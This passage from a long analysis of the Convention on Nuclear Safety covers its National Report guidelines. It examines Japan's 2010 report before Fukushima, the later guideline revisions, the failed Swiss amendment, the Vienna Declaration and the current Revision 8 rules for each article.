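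A case in which a country changed what it did because of its report or another country's questions would be better evidence, but neither the summaries of the 1999, 2002 and 2008 meetings nor GAO's study documents one. The closest example is from the United States. After other parties questioned its 2008 report, it agreed to discuss stricter radiation standards, including their costs and benefits, with state governments and licence holders. GAO did not report any change in the standards.

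Representatives of China and Pakistan told GAO that the Convention had helped make their regulators more independent and effective. That would be a more important result, but GAO did not link it to a particular report or question, or describe what the two governments had changed. Russian officials gave a more concrete example. Contacts made at review meetings had led Russia and Finland to start developing a system to improve communication between their plant operators. In that case the meetings seem to have mattered more than the reports.

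The parties noted in 2002 that several countries had passed new laws or reorganised their regulators since the first meeting. The timing suggests that the review process may have contributed, but there were other influences. The United States and 20 other countries and international organisations had contributed $1.9 billion to improve safety in countries with Soviet-designed reactors. The NRC had been using its assistance programmes to promote independent regulators since the early 1990s, before the Convention existed. Countries that wanted to join the European Union had a further incentive to make such changes.

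The closure of old reactors suggests how strong that incentive was. The EU made membership conditional on shutting down eight Soviet-designed reactors in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia, and all eight closed. Russia, which faced no such condition, was still operating 11 reactors of the Chernobyl type in 2010, more than 13 years after the Convention entered into force. Its regulators told GAO that they had made adequate upgrades and that the reactors would keep running for the foreseeable future. The State Department correctly objected that the Convention was never meant to close reactors. The guidelines suggested that a state explain its position on keeping each plant in operation, but the other parties had no power to overrule it.

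## 2011 to 2017: Fukushima, the rewritten guidelines and the failed amendment

When governments negotiated the Convention, they worried most about Soviet-designed reactors in countries that could not afford to upgrade them. The worst accident since then happened in Japan, one of the richest parties to the Convention. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and the tsunami that followed cut off power at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six reactors on the Pacific coast, and three reactor cores melted.

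Japan had reported to every review meeting. Its fifth report, the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010), dates from September 2010, six months before the accident. Readers can therefore check what Japan had told the other parties about its regulator, its coastal sites and its preparations for a severe accident.

### What Japan had reported

NISA (the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency), then Japan's nuclear regulator, wrote Japan's report to fit Revision 3 of the reporting guidelines. The IAEA issued Revision 3 on 4 April 2011, three weeks after the accident, but according to the report, the parties had already adopted the text at their extraordinary meeting in September 2009. NISA found it clearer and more detailed than earlier versions, and revised the whole report instead of just updating the previous one.

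For Article 8(2), on the regulator's status, Revision 3 of the IAEA's guidelines suggested that a state describe the regulator's place in government and how the state separates it from agencies that promote nuclear energy. Japan answered both points. Its regulator, NISA, belonged to the energy agency of METI, the economy ministry, which was also in charge of the use of nuclear power. Japan argued that the separation was still effective because the energy agency took no part in NISA's decisions. It added that the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body in the Cabinet Office with a staff of about 100, audited NISA's work.

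Elsewhere, the report mixes safety regulation with promotion of the nuclear industry. NISA prepared it with help from the energy agency and the federation of electricity companies, among others. In the chapter on existing plants, NISA wrote that few reactors were under construction in Japan, and that the industry needed to maintain its skills by "capturing overseas markets" until the replacement of old reactors got going in 2030. This may have been sensible industrial policy, but it was odd for a safety regulator to include it in this report.

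The chapter on siting, under Article 17, never mentions tsunamis, although it notes that all Japan's plants are on the coast because they use sea water for cooling. Another chapter lists an advisory working group on earthquakes, tsunamis and geology, so NISA was aware of the subject. On natural hazards other than earthquakes, the siting chapter quotes a general rule that the most important equipment must withstand "the severest conditions of anticipated natural phenomena". It does not identify those phenomena or state how severe Japan expected them to be.

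Article 17(3) requires states to re-evaluate their sites as necessary, and Revision 3 suggested reporting the results of recent re-evaluations. Japan wrote only one sentence about results, saying that its plants had large grounds and were therefore generally thought to be little affected by nearby changes in population or land use. The chapter has more than a page on the procedure for environmental impact assessments.

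Under Article 18, on design, Japan claimed that its safety measures made a severe accident so unlikely as to be "technologically inconceivable". It regarded preparing to manage such an accident as a way to make a low risk even lower. The safety analyses it described began mainly with a single equipment failure or operator error and checked that the plant could cope, but a tsunami can disable many pieces of equipment at once, including the backups.

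### What the other parties had asked

At the 2008 review meeting, the other parties recorded seven Challenges for Japan, and its 2010 report responds to each. One was to improve its periodic safety reviews and consider back-fitting, which means upgrading existing plants to meet newer design standards. Japan replied that its ten-yearly reviews covered how the operator ran the plant but not the plant's design. It explained that back-fitting "has not been institutionalized" because its plants had been built with generous safety margins. It did reassess safety whenever important new knowledge about design came to light.

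In another Challenge, the parties wanted Japan to act on the recommendations of a team of senior foreign regulators, organised by the IAEA, that had reviewed Japan's regulator, NISA, in June 2007. Japan's report reproduces the team's compliments and three general findings, but refers readers to a website for the recommendations. Japan had planned to invite the team back in February 2010 but postponed the visit, saying it would be more useful once NISA had made its improvements.

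Japan's new inspection system, which took effect in January 2009, is the best candidate for a change that the review brought about. The parties had made its completion a Challenge in 2008, partly because of past cases of falsified inspection data. But NISA had started work on the system in 2005, so the Challenge can at most have sped it up.

Two more Challenges concerned earthquakes, and Japan reported on both at length. In July 2007 an earthquake struck the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which has seven reactors and belongs to TEPCO, which also ran Fukushima Daiichi. Ground acceleration at Unit 1 reached 680 gal (a gal is one centimetre per second squared), while the designers had assumed a maximum of 273. The running reactors shut down safely, but in all seven reactor buildings water spilled from the spent fuel pools, which keep used fuel cool. The doorway of the emergency response room buckled,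 so staff had to set up a temporary headquarters elsewhere, which delayed their communications.

These events were well known abroad. The IAEA sent three missions to the plant, and people from 28 countries attended a workshop nearby in 2008. Foreign regulators could have learned from them, well before Fukushima, that a natural event can far exceed a plant's design assumptions, affect several reactors at once and keep staff out of the rooms they need. The guidelines adopted in 2009 did not cover the last two points.

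Japan also reported on its emergency drills. In October 2008 about 4,000 people, including local residents, took part in a two-day exercise that assumed an accident only at Unit 3 of Fukushima Daiichi. In 2011 three of the plant's reactors melted down, including Unit 3.

### Whether the format hid the weaknesses

Japan's government and parliament, the IAEA and the OECD all investigated the accident. Japan's private Sasakawa Peace Foundation later wrote that the accident had "put an end to the myth of nuclear safety". The parliament's commission concluded in 2012 that the regulators had been too close to the industry to supervise it properly. It also found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power at Fukushima Daiichi.

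The format let anyone who read the Article 8 chapter see that NISA belonged to a ministry with an interest in nuclear power. The parties had been expressing concern about the independence of some regulators since 1999, and Japan listed independence among the matters on which it had acted or was acting in response to the 2008 meeting. Yet its chapter on the regulator's status defends the existing arrangement and announces no change. Back-fitting was just as visible in the report. The other parties had identified the right problem and received a frank answer, but all they could do next was ask again three years later.

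The danger from tsunamis, by contrast, was not apparent from Japan's report, and the guidelines were only partly to blame. Revision 3 suggested that states describe how they had designed their plants to withstand external events such as flooding. Japan could have given the height of the wave that each coastal plant could withstand and the evidence for that figure. But the guidelines did not ask for figures, so a general rule about natural phenomena was enough. To object, a foreign regulator would have had to notice that one subject was missing from a report of more than 180 pages.

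The review of this report also came too late to help, because the parties met to discuss it in April 2011, a month after the accident. Their earlier opportunities were the meetings from 1999 to 2008, and the Challenges of 2008 suggest that they concentrated on earthquakes, the hazard they had just seen.

Japan took its regulator out of the economy ministry in 2012, when it replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The new body produced Japan's next report, *National Report of Japan for the Sixth Review Meeting* (2013). The Convention was meant to encourage this kind of institutional reform, but it took the Fukushima accident to bring it about.

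### The 2012 meeting and the new guidelines

The parties held a second extraordinary meeting in Vienna in August 2012 to discuss the lessons of Fukushima before their next regular meeting. The main results for National Reports were agreed changes to the guidelines, which the IAEA issued as Revision 4 in April 2013, and a new working group on the effectiveness and transparency of the Convention. More changes followed in Revision 5, which the IAEA's list of revisions dates to 16 January 2015.

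A comparison of Revision 3 with Revision 4 and Revision 5 shows which subjects the parties added to the suggestions for each article.

| Article | Added in Revision 4 (2013) | Added in Revision 5 (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| 8(2), regulator's status | How the state assures the regulator's independence | Independence in safety decisions; separation from bodies that use nuclear energy as well as those that promote it |
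| 9, licence holder | How the licence holder communicates with the public | How the state ensures that the licence holder has the staff, equipment, money and powers to manage an accident on site |
| 11, money and staff | Extra staff for severe accidents, including contractors and people from other plants | Money for a radiological emergency |
| 14(1), safety assessment | Significant results for individual plants, not only for each reactor type | Re-evaluation of assumptions about hazards; how assessments take account of new evidence |
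| 16(1), emergency plans | Adequate resources and authority to manage an accident; lessons from exercises; arrangements with neighbouring states | Sites with several reactors; the chain of command |
| 17(1), siting | Failure of several units; loss of infrastructure; access to the site after an event; chained natural hazards | Nothing new |
| 18(1), design | Chained natural hazards | Spent fuel pools; keeping the containment intact in natural hazards worse than the plant's design allowed for |
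| 19(4), accident procedures | Nothing new | Accidents at sites with several reactors |

Most of these additions correspond to something that went wrong in Japan. In the guidelines, chained natural hazards are events in which one causes another, and the first example is a tsunami caused by an earthquake. The containment is the structure around a reactor meant to keep radioactive material in if the other barriers fail. Spent fuel pools did not appear among the design items until 2015, although they had been a major worry during the accident and had overflowed at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007.

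Revision 4 also expanded the list of matters suggested for the summary of a National Report, from five in Revision 3 to eleven. The new ones included corrective actions after accidents, lessons from emergency drills, steps to inform the public, and the findings of international review missions such as the one that visited NISA in 2007. The parties had previously been "encouraged" to cover these missions and were now "strongly encouraged" to do so. Revision 5 also suggested that states describe their plans for future missions and what they had done to publish the results.

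Revision 4 also changed the passage on the IAEA safety standards. Revision 3 had mentioned the Safety Requirements and, if appropriate, the Safety Guides as sources of valuable guidance. In Revision 4 the parties agreed that the standards, in particular the Fundamentals and Requirements, "provide a basis for what constitutes a high level of safety". A state still only "could" refer to them in its report, and the guidelines did not require it to follow them.

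In Revision 5, the parties slightly changed the report's purpose. Writing it was now explicitly a self-assessment, focused on Challenges and what the state had done about them since the last meeting. States were also to identify Challenges of their own, so that they would not simply wait for other countries to find their weaknesses. The regulator was to invite licence holders to help write the report and attend the review meeting.

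At least one change made the guidelines less demanding. Under Revision 4, reporting on the law, the regulator and emergency planning was "considered applicable" to states without nuclear plants, but Revision 5 only encouraged those states to report on these subjects.

### What the new items would have changed for Japan

If Japan had written its 2010 report using Revision 5, the item on chained natural hazards would have made the largest difference to the siting chapter. NISA could still have left out tsunamis, but the omission would have been obvious to anyone who compared the chapter with the guidelines. The item on hazard assumptions might also have helped, because it calls for an account of how a state responds to new evidence, such as the warning that reached the regulators in 2006.

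The items on independence would probably have changed very little. Japan had already described how the law and the Nuclear Safety Commission protected NISA's independence, and it could have submitted the same paragraphs again. Other regulators could read this account, and perhaps doubt it, but they could not change the structure of the Japanese government.

Like the old items, the new ones call for overviews, arrangements and measures, and almost never for a quantity. A state can therefore truthfully report that it has considered tsunamis even if it considered only one five metres high, on a coast where waves have reached twice that height. A question such as "What is the highest flood that each plant can withstand, and how often do you expect a higher one?" would be much harder to answer with a general rule.

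Perhaps the most serious objection is that the parties were preparing for the accident that had just happened. Multiple units at one site, infrastructure, site access and spent fuel pools are sensible subjects, but most of them had already come up after the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa earthquake, four years before Fukushima, and the parties added them to the guidelines only after a disaster. The delay is understandable when governments decide by consensus, and it suggests that the guidelines will usually lag behind what the best-informed regulators know.

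### The Swiss proposal

Some governments thought better reports were not enough. Switzerland proposed amending Article 18, which covers design and construction. The new text would have required states to ensure that plants were designed and built with the aims of preventing accidents and, if one happened, limiting its effects and avoiding releases that would contaminate land outside the site for a long time. These aims would also have applied to existing plants, in order to identify and make appropriate safety improvements.

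The proposal set a result against which other parties could judge a plant. The existing Article 18 requires several levels of protection against a release of radioactive material, to prevent accidents and mitigate their consequences, but it does not specify what sort of release the design must avoid. The proposal was still not the kind of technical standard that Austria and Turkey had wanted in 1994. It contained no dose limit, wall thickness or flood height, and an engineer could have met it in many ways.

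The sentence about existing plants was probably the most expensive part. A company designing a new reactor can add a stronger containment or a system to catch molten fuel at a fairly early stage, but in a plant that has been running for thirty years, the same change may be very costly or physically impossible. Article 6 already requires "all reasonably practicable improvements" to existing plants, which lets a government consider what is feasible. The Swiss text used the word "appropriate", but it was not clear how much freedom that would leave governments.

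The parties could not agree on the proposal at their sixth review meeting in the spring of 2014. Under the Convention, two thirds of the parties present and voting can send an amendment that lacks consensus to a diplomatic conference, and the parties voted to hold one within a year. This vote was only to consider the proposal. The conference had to seek consensus and, if that failed, could adopt an amendment only by a vote of two thirds of all the parties.

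Support for the amendment came mainly from Europe. In July 2014 the European Union adopted a directive that made a similar safety objective binding on its members. For existing plants, the directive used the objective as a reference for reasonably practicable improvements. EU governments therefore had little to lose from a similar treaty obligation, and might have gained some assurance about reactors beyond their borders.

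The United States led the opposition. One objection was that ratification would take years and might never reach the required three quarters of the parties. Another was that an amendment would bind only the parties that accepted it, creating two classes of members, and the countries most reluctant to upgrade their plants would presumably not accept it. Both objections are sound, but they apply to almost any amendment of a treaty with these terms. The United States also had an obvious interest in avoiding a binding duty to modify its reactors, because it had by far the most of any country and many were decades old.

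### The Vienna Declaration

The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. The parties did not adopt the amendment. Instead they agreed by consensus on the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains three principles:

- Designers and builders of new plants should aim to prevent accidents. If an accident does happen, the plant should limit any release that would cause long-term contamination off site, and should avoid early releases and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures.
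- States should have existing plants assessed comprehensively and regularly throughout their lifetime, to find improvements that would bring them closer to this objective. They should carry out reasonably practicable or achievable improvements in good time.
- National rules should take account of the relevant IAEA safety standards and, where appropriate, of good practices that the review meetings have identified.

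The first principle covers much of what Switzerland had wanted for new plants and is in some ways more specific, since it mentions early releases. For old plants, the Declaration makes the objective a guide for improvements. A state only has to show that it has looked for ways to get closer to the objective and has done what is reasonable, not that a thirty-year-old reactor would avoid long-term contamination. The third principle endorses the IAEA standards politically, but states need only take them into account.

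The Declaration is a political commitment. It did not amend the Convention, so no parliament had to ratify it and it applied to every party at once. For the same reason, a government that ignores it does not breach the treaty.

It worked mainly through the National Reports. The parties agreed to reflect the principles in their actions, and particularly in their reports, starting with those for the seventh review meeting in 2017. They singled out Article 18 and also mentioned the articles on existing plants, safety assessment, siting and operation. States were therefore to cover non-binding principles in reports that the treaty required.

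### How the principles reached the guidelines

One part of the Swiss idea had entered the guidelines before the conference met. Revision 5, dated January 2015, suggests that states describe measures to keep the containment intact, and refers in particular to natural hazards more severe than those the plant was designed for. Revision 6 kept the item, and the IAEA's English text of that revision gives the aim as "to avoid long term off-site contamination". This is almost the same as Switzerland's aim, but the item covers measures at only one barrier, "where appropriate", and does not address whether the plant as a whole would achieve the result.

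Revision 5 made a smaller change in the same direction. Revision 4 had suggested that states describe design changes to prevent accidents beyond those the plant was designed for, "or to mitigate their radiological consequences". Revision 5 replaced the "or" with "and", so a full answer had to cover both prevention and mitigation. Japan's 2010 report, for example, had relied heavily on prevention and claimed that a severe accident was practically inconceivable.

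The seventh review meeting took place in March and April 2017, and Revision 6 of the guidelines followed in January 2018. Its introduction mentions the Vienna Declaration in one paragraph, which records only that the parties adopted it and when. The suggestions for a national report's introduction, summary and individual articles do not include reporting on the Declaration's three principles. A drafter would have to read the Declaration itself to learn that it called for anything in the report.

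This is surprising, because reporting was the Declaration's main practical tool. The parties adopt the guidelines by consensus, so a few reluctant governments could have blocked a new item, although the text alone does not show whether any did. But a state that answers the existing suggestions on periodic safety assessments, hazard assumptions, design improvements and containment will have addressed much of the second principle, even if it does not mention the Declaration.

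Revision 6 also invites states that wish to report on other types of civil reactor to use the same format, a step towards what Finland and Sweden had urged in 1994. For readers outside government, the most useful reform of the period was probably the 2017 switch to publication by default, because a report would now be published if the state did nothing, whereas previously it would not.

### A retreat or a shortcut

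Supporters of the amendment could reasonably call the Declaration a retreat. It replaced a binding duty with a political one, and its wording is weaker for existing plants, which make up nearly all the risk for decades to come. A treaty obligation would also have lasted longer. Each new party would have accepted it as law, and citizens or legislators could have cited it against their own government. Political declarations are easier to forget, and the single paragraph in Revision 6 is discouraging.

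The opposing view is that the Declaration achieved most of what an amendment could have, and did so years earlier. If a party to the amended treaty had kept running an unsuitable reactor, the other parties could only have questioned it at a review meeting, which they can also do under the Declaration. In 1994, Blix had made a similar point about binding and non-binding texts. The Declaration also covers the United States, which might well have stayed outside the amendment.

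On balance, the second view is more convincing, at least while states report on the principles and other parties ask about them. An amendment that only European countries had ratified would have added little to the EU's own directive. But the argument depends on the quality of the reports, because the Declaration adds no real standard to them if states can satisfy it with a paragraph of general assurances.

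Japan's 2010 report shows how this could happen. A government that sincerely believed a severe accident was inconceivable would have reported that its plants met both the first principle and the Swiss amendment. Making the objective binding would not have corrected that belief. The second principle would have been harder to satisfy, because it calls for regular and comprehensive assessments of existing plants, and Japan had told the other parties in writing that its ten-yearly reviews did not cover design. The other parties could have cited an agreed principle in objecting to that answer, whereas in 2008 they had only a Challenge to cite.

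## The guidelines in force since March 2025: the general rules

Revision 8 of the IAEA's guidelines on National Reports, the current version, has 17 pages and a one-page annex. About two-thirds of the text lists what a state might write about each article. The 33 numbered paragraphs before those lists contain the general rules for any report.

Paragraph 6 retains the 1998 conflict between each party's freedom to write its report as it likes and the need for reports that other parties can compare. The parties deal with this by describing a standard format in some detail and letting any state depart from it. Under paragraph 29, a report's introduction should explain its structure and main features, "in particular if different from these Guidelines". A government may therefore arrange its report plant by plant, but other parties will expect it to explain why. Using the standard format is also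 less work, because the government doesn't have to design its own.

### A common format

The reports are alike mostly because they use the treaty's own numbering. Under paragraphs 7 and 13, a state should link every piece of information to a particular article, divide its chapters by sub-article, and use the article numbers for all its headings. Every report that follows the format therefore covers the regulator's independence under Article 8(2), where a reader comparing ten countries can find it quickly. Parties also post questions on a secure website and sort them by article, which would be difficult if each report organized its chapters differently.

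Each chapter should open with the full text of the article, which puts the obligation directly above the state's account of how it has complied.

Paragraph 24 recommends an order for each chapter:

1. a summary statement on how the state has implemented the obligation
2. the main national laws, regulations and administrative arrangements
3. how the regulator, the licence holders and any other responsible organisations put these into practice, and with what results
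4. the regulator's review and control activities
5. a brief summary of changes since the last report.

A state can add its plans for corrective action, including any international help it needs, and its plans for new plants.

In a chapter on radiation, for instance, a state would first state that it keeps doses low, then give its legal dose limits. It would then describe the protection programmes at its plants, the doses workers received, the checks its inspectors made, and any changes over the three years. Separating rules from practice probably matters most, since a reader of Japan's 2010 chapter on siting could easily have mistaken a general rule for the practice. Under paragraph 6, a report should also distinguish the regulator's actions from the licence holders'.

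A report should stand alone, so that reviewers do not have to consult earlier ones. It should also be fairly short. For a country with operating plants, the parties suggest about 150 pages without annexes, which leaves roughly ten for each of Articles 6 to 19. That may be enough for a small nuclear programme, but a country with dozens of reactors cannot describe each one. Paragraph 6 therefore recommends aggregated data, generic analyses and overall trends, with issues at particular plants included only "where appropriate".

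Supporting data can go into annexes, but the main text should contain all the key information reviewers need to judge how the state is meeting the treaty's objectives.

A complete, stand-alone report has to repeat much of the previous one. In 2002 and 2008 the parties complained that they could not easily find what had changed. The summary of changes in each chapter is a reasonable remedy if states write more than a sentence.

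The IAEA's Rules of Procedure add firmer requirements. National Reports must be in English, and states must submit them at least seven and a half months before the meeting. Each state pays for its own translation, so reporting in English costs some countries more than others.

The format does much less to make the contents of reports comparable, because Revision 8 still has no common set of safety indicators.

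### What carries over from one report to the next

The general rules also make it harder for a state to leave an awkward subject out of its next report. Paragraphs 6, 19 and 31 all recommend that a report respond to the Challenges and Suggestions that a Country Group recorded for the state at the previous meeting.

Suppose that in April 2026 a group recorded a regulator's shortage of inspectors as a Challenge. The state should respond in the Summary of its next report, which is due by late August 2028, ahead of the April 2029 meeting. It would presumably also cover the shortage in its chapter on the regulator. The IAEA's 2023 edition of the review guidelines includes a template that prompts other parties to check whether a report addresses every earlier Challenge and Suggestion, and whether the state could have done more.

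The state can report that recruitment is still a problem, much as Japan reported in 2010 that it had not introduced back-fitting. But it has to tell foreign regulators this in writing, and again three years later if nothing has changed.

Recommendations that the parties adopt in a plenary session have a firmer basis, because both the guidelines and the Rules of Procedure cover them. Under Rule 39, each party "shall report" to the review meeting on any action it has taken in response to these recommendations, but the rule does not oblige it to take any.

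The process for common issues is looser. After the 2023 meeting, its president recommended that the parties report on their progress with eight issues that had come up in several Country Groups. In April 2026, the Contracting Parties recorded that all parties with nuclear power plants had addressed the eight issues in their reports. This is the parties' assessment of their own reports, and it does not show how thoroughly they addressed the issues.

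For the next reports, the president of the 2026 meeting recommended five issues:

- staffing, including the transfer of knowledge from an ageing workforce
- extreme weather
- the use of artificial intelligence in activities related to nuclear safety
- emergency preparedness in circumstances such as natural disasters and armed conflicts
- reliable supply chains.

States are to describe their "current national situation" on each item, which is less demanding than reporting progress. A government could answer the item on supply chains by describing its difficulties, without promising to address them.

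The parties can suggest further topics at their organisational meeting. They may also ask the IAEA to prepare a report on significant safety issues, drawing on all the information available to it. States should then respond to any relevant issues in their own reports. This gives the agency some influence over what states write about, but only when the parties ask for such a report.

The findings of international review missions are potentially the most valuable material in a National Report, because they come from outsiders who have visited the country, while the rest of the report is the state's own account. The guidelines are not quite consistent about reporting these findings. Paragraph 19 "strongly encourages" states to address the results, while under paragraph 31 the Summary "should" cover the results, the state's progress on them and its plans for follow-up. Both paragraphs have little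 effect on a state that never invites a mission, since it has no findings to report.

### How binding the wording is

The guidelines are advisory as a whole, but the choice of verb shows how strongly the parties recommend something.

| Wording | Examples in Revision 8 | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| "shall" | Reports "shall illustrate" how states have achieved the treaty's objectives (paragraph 4) | Adds little to the duty to report in Article 5 |
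| "mandatory" | A new party's first report on its existing plants (Article 6) | Largely restates a treaty duty |
| "should" | Format; order of chapters; responses to Challenges and Suggestions | A recommendation; other parties may ask why a state did otherwise |
| "encouraged" | Mission results; most reporting by states without plants; publication | An invitation |
| "could", "might", "may" | References to IAEA safety standards; the lists for each article; annexes | An option |

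The only "shall" is a weak requirement. Paragraph 4 bases it on Article 1 of the Convention, which sets out the treaty's objectives and does not mention reports. A state that reports on each obligation, as Article 5 requires, will ordinarily also have illustrated how it is achieving those objectives.

The guidelines make these items mandatory in a state's first report after joining. The items largely match those that the 1998 guidelines suggested for existing plants, including the state's position on each plant. If Iran joined the Convention, for example, it would have to cover these items for its Bushehr plant.

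Most of this would be compulsory even without the guidelines. Article 6 requires a new party to have its existing plants reviewed, and Article 5 requires it to report on the review. The guidelines alone probably cannot make the more detailed items binding. If a new party reported on its safety reviews but gave no reasons for keeping a particular reactor open, it could cite paragraph 33, under which the treaty text prevails over any item that might seem to extend it.

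For later reports, the guidelines list only what states "typically" include under Article 6. The parties have come to treat the article as a continuing duty to reassess and improve their plants. The guidelines record this practice but do not present it as a treaty requirement.

Rule 39 of the Rules of Procedure, like paragraph 6, gives each party the right to choose the form, length and structure of its report, but it adds the words "in accordance with the Guidelines regarding National Reports". A strict reader could argue that these words make the guidelines compulsory.

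The argument is weak because the guidelines themselves confirm each party's right to choose. They more plausibly mean that a state should start from the standard format and have a reason for departing from it. The strict reading is also more persuasive for chapter numbers than for content, since Article 22 of the treaty provides only for guidelines on "form and structure".

Rule 47 allows the parties to consult the annex to the Final Act of the 1994 conference when they apply the Rules. A party that wanted better evidence from another could therefore cite the word "demonstrate" in the annex, but the annex is not binding either.

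### The IAEA safety standards as an optional yardstick

Paragraph 20 describes the IAEA safety standards as "objective, transparent and technologically neutral" and as valuable guidance on how to meet the treaty's obligations. The claim of neutrality is relevant to India's objection in 1994 that two countries can reach the same safety objective with different engineering. Three decades after governments refused to write technical standards into the treaty, the wording is still cautious, and the paragraph says only that a state "could" refer to the standards in its report.

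If a state refers to the IAEA's safety standards in its report, other parties can compare its national rules with the IAEA's requirements and ask about any gaps. Otherwise they have to make the comparison themselves or accept the state's own view of which steps are appropriate. *The Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2024), an anniversary article from the IAEA, says the review lets all parties assess whether countries are meeting the relevant international standards. This is somewhat overstated, because a report can follow the guidelines in full without mentioning any standards.

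Changing "could" to "should" would be a modest reform. It would not make the standards binding, and it would fit the Vienna Declaration, under which national rules are to take account of those standards.

### Parties without reactors

Countries without nuclear power plants should follow the same format but need cover only the articles they consider appropriate. Paragraph 26 particularly encourages them to report on their laws, regulator and emergency preparedness (Articles 7, 8 and 16). Paragraph 27 also encourages them to report on the responsibility of licence holders, the priority given to safety, and radiation protection (Articles 9, 10 and 15), and welcomes reports on other relevant activities.

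The parties may not be able to make all this optional. Article 5 calls for a report on each obligation, and some obligations apply to countries without plants. Article 16(3) requires such a country to take appropriate steps to prepare and test emergency plans if an accident at a nearby foreign plant would be likely to affect it. The guidelines' entry for Article 16(3) states that the country "should" describe its plans, but paragraph 26 only encourages it to report on Article 16.

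Paragraph 33 does not resolve this mismatch, because it covers items that might extend a treaty obligation, not passages that might weaken one. But the guidelines are advisory and cannot release a state from a treaty duty, so a country with a foreign reactor near its border would be unwise to rely on paragraph 26.

Some governments in this group still do not report, despite the lighter rules. A country with no plants and a small regulatory staff may see little benefit in writing even a short report, although its neighbours may have good reason to read about its emergency plans.

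A country planning its first plant is expected to report more. Paragraph 28 encourages it to report on how it will regulate the plant under Articles 10 to 19. Before construction begins, it should also report on all the necessary steps it has taken or plans to take, including long-term planning and creating the infrastructure it needs. This is sensible, because advice from foreign regulators costs much less to follow at that stage. By April 2026, Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye were already building their first plants.

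### Voluntary practices in the annex

The annex still invites states to report on other civil reactors in the same format. It also encourages them to publish their National Reports, or at least summaries.

Reports are now published after the review meeting by default, so this encouragement matters mainly for earlier publication. When the parties met in April 2026, only twelve of the 85 reports were public on the IAEA's website, including those of Argentina, Canada, France and Switzerland. Some governments used their own websites instead, as the UK government did for its tenth report. Early publication lets researchers and campaigners raise concerns with their own regulator before the other parties discuss the report.

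The annex also encourages states to publish the questions they received and their answers, or summaries of them, without naming the countries that asked. These stay private unless the state publishes them. The answers are likely to reveal more than the report, because other regulators, rather than the state itself, choose the subjects. Leaving out the names lets a regulator ask an ally an awkward question without being publicly identified.

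According to the annex, many countries also use published reports to train staff, because the reports clearly set out how a country regulates nuclear safety. This may particularly help a new regulator, which can read how several established regulators have organised the same task.

### What changed from Revision 7

Very little changed in March 2025. Revision 7, which the IAEA issued on 24 November 2023, contains the same general rules, the same single use of "mandatory" and the same annex. The 2025 text differs in punctuation and spelling, and adds "and" before the last item in some lists. It keeps an obvious error in paragraph 1, which refers to reports "required and Article 5" instead of "required under Article 5".

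The one change to the general rules that a drafter might notice is in paragraph 6, which now refers readers to Annex V of the review guidelines, rather than Annex IV, for Suggestions and Challenges. The reference changed because the method for forming Country Groups moved from Annex III to Annex IV of those guidelines, and the old Annex IV became Annex V. This followed a third extraordinary meeting in September 2024, where, according to the IAEA, the parties adopted 13 proposals on the review process, covering matters such as the categories of parties, the formation of Country Groups and the identification of good practices.

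The reforms of 2024 therefore changed how parties review reports, but not the advice on writing them. This spared drafters already working on reports due in September 2025 from having to reorganise them. But the parties passed up a chance to add common indicators or to bring the Vienna Declaration's principles into the guidelines.

A working group is to carry out a coordinated editorial review of the reporting guidelines, the review guidelines and the Rules of Procedure. Changes to any of them need consensus at a review meeting or an extraordinary meeting. Unless the parties call an extraordinary meeting first, states will write their 2028 reports under the current rules.

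## The guidelines in force since March 2025: what each article asks for

Most items in Revision 8's lists for Articles 6 to 19 are short phrases, such as "Power for legal actions", and the drafter decides how much to write about each. From Article 10 onwards, nearly all the lists open with the state's arrangements and regulatory requirements on the subject, and "Regulatory review and control activities" occurs twenty times, usually at the end. The items in between vary much more, and a foreign regulator will learn most from the answers to them.

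### Existing plants (Article 6)

Article 6 concerns the review, improvement and, if necessary, closure of existing plants. For reports after the first, the IAEA guidelines list what states typically include:

- an updated list of plants
- significant safety issues, including events of the last three years, and the state's response
- planned upgrades for each type or generation of plant
- plants that the state has decided to shut down
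- the state's position on keeping its plants in operation, and how it took account of safety and other considerations.

The last item explicitly includes plants that do not comply with Articles 10 to 19. It is probably the most uncomfortable item in the guidelines, because a state that answers fully may have to admit in writing that it is running a plant in breach of the treaty. A government can avoid this by stating that all its plants comply, but other parties can then check that claim against the later chapters of its report.

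States can report completed upgrades under Article 18, so a reader who wants a plant's full history of improvements may have to read both chapters.

Some states report on more than the treaty covers. ASNR's *French National Report for the 10th Review Meeting in 2026* (2025) includes research reactors and ITER, the international fusion project. The NRC limits the American report to commercial power plants, but its Summary has two pages on fuel damage in February 2021 at a test reactor belonging to NIST, the federal standards institute. A badly seated fuel element overheated and a small amount of fuel melted. The dose beyond the site would have been less than 1 millirem; the annual limit for the public is 100. The NRC did not let the reactor restart until March 2023. This is more detail than the guidelines suggest for any single event.

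### The law, the regulator and the licence holder (Articles 7 to 9)

Article 7 requires national safety rules, a licensing system that forbids running a plant without a licence, an inspection system, and enforcement powers that include suspending or revoking a licence. The guidelines suggest that reports give an overview of each. They also suggest covering some matters the treaty leaves out, such as how the state revises its rules and how the public takes part in licensing.

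Most items under Article 7 concern powers and procedures. One exception is the state's experience with legal actions and enforcement, which matters because an unused power may not deter anyone. The NRC, for example, reports that it can fine a company up to $372,240 per violation per day. To judge how strict the NRC is, a reader also needs to know how often it imposes fines and for what. The American report includes a table of enforcement actions under Article 9 instead of Article 7.

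Article 8(1) requires a regulator with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The guidelines list twelve items for this paragraph, on topics such as the regulator's legal basis, structure, management, openness and advisory committees. Two items cover developments in its staff and money over the past three years, and another is a statement on whether its resources are adequate. Article 8(2), on the regulator's separation from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, has only three items.

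Unusually, the guidelines for Article 9 suggest that a state quote the law that gives the licence holder prime responsibility for safety. They also suggest describing how the licence holder meets that responsibility, how the regulator checks that it does, and how the licence holder communicates with the public. After Fukushima, the parties added a final item on the means to manage an accident on site.

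ASNR follows this list closely. It quotes the article of the French Environment Code that makes the operator responsible, then traces that responsibility through EDF, which runs the power plants. The chief executive delegates it to a group executive director, who delegates it to the head of nuclear production, who delegates it to the director of each plant. At each level, a separate safety organisation gives the manager its own view of how the company is performing. Readers can therefore tell who is accountable at a given plant, but not whether a plant director would shut down a reactor against the wishes of head office.

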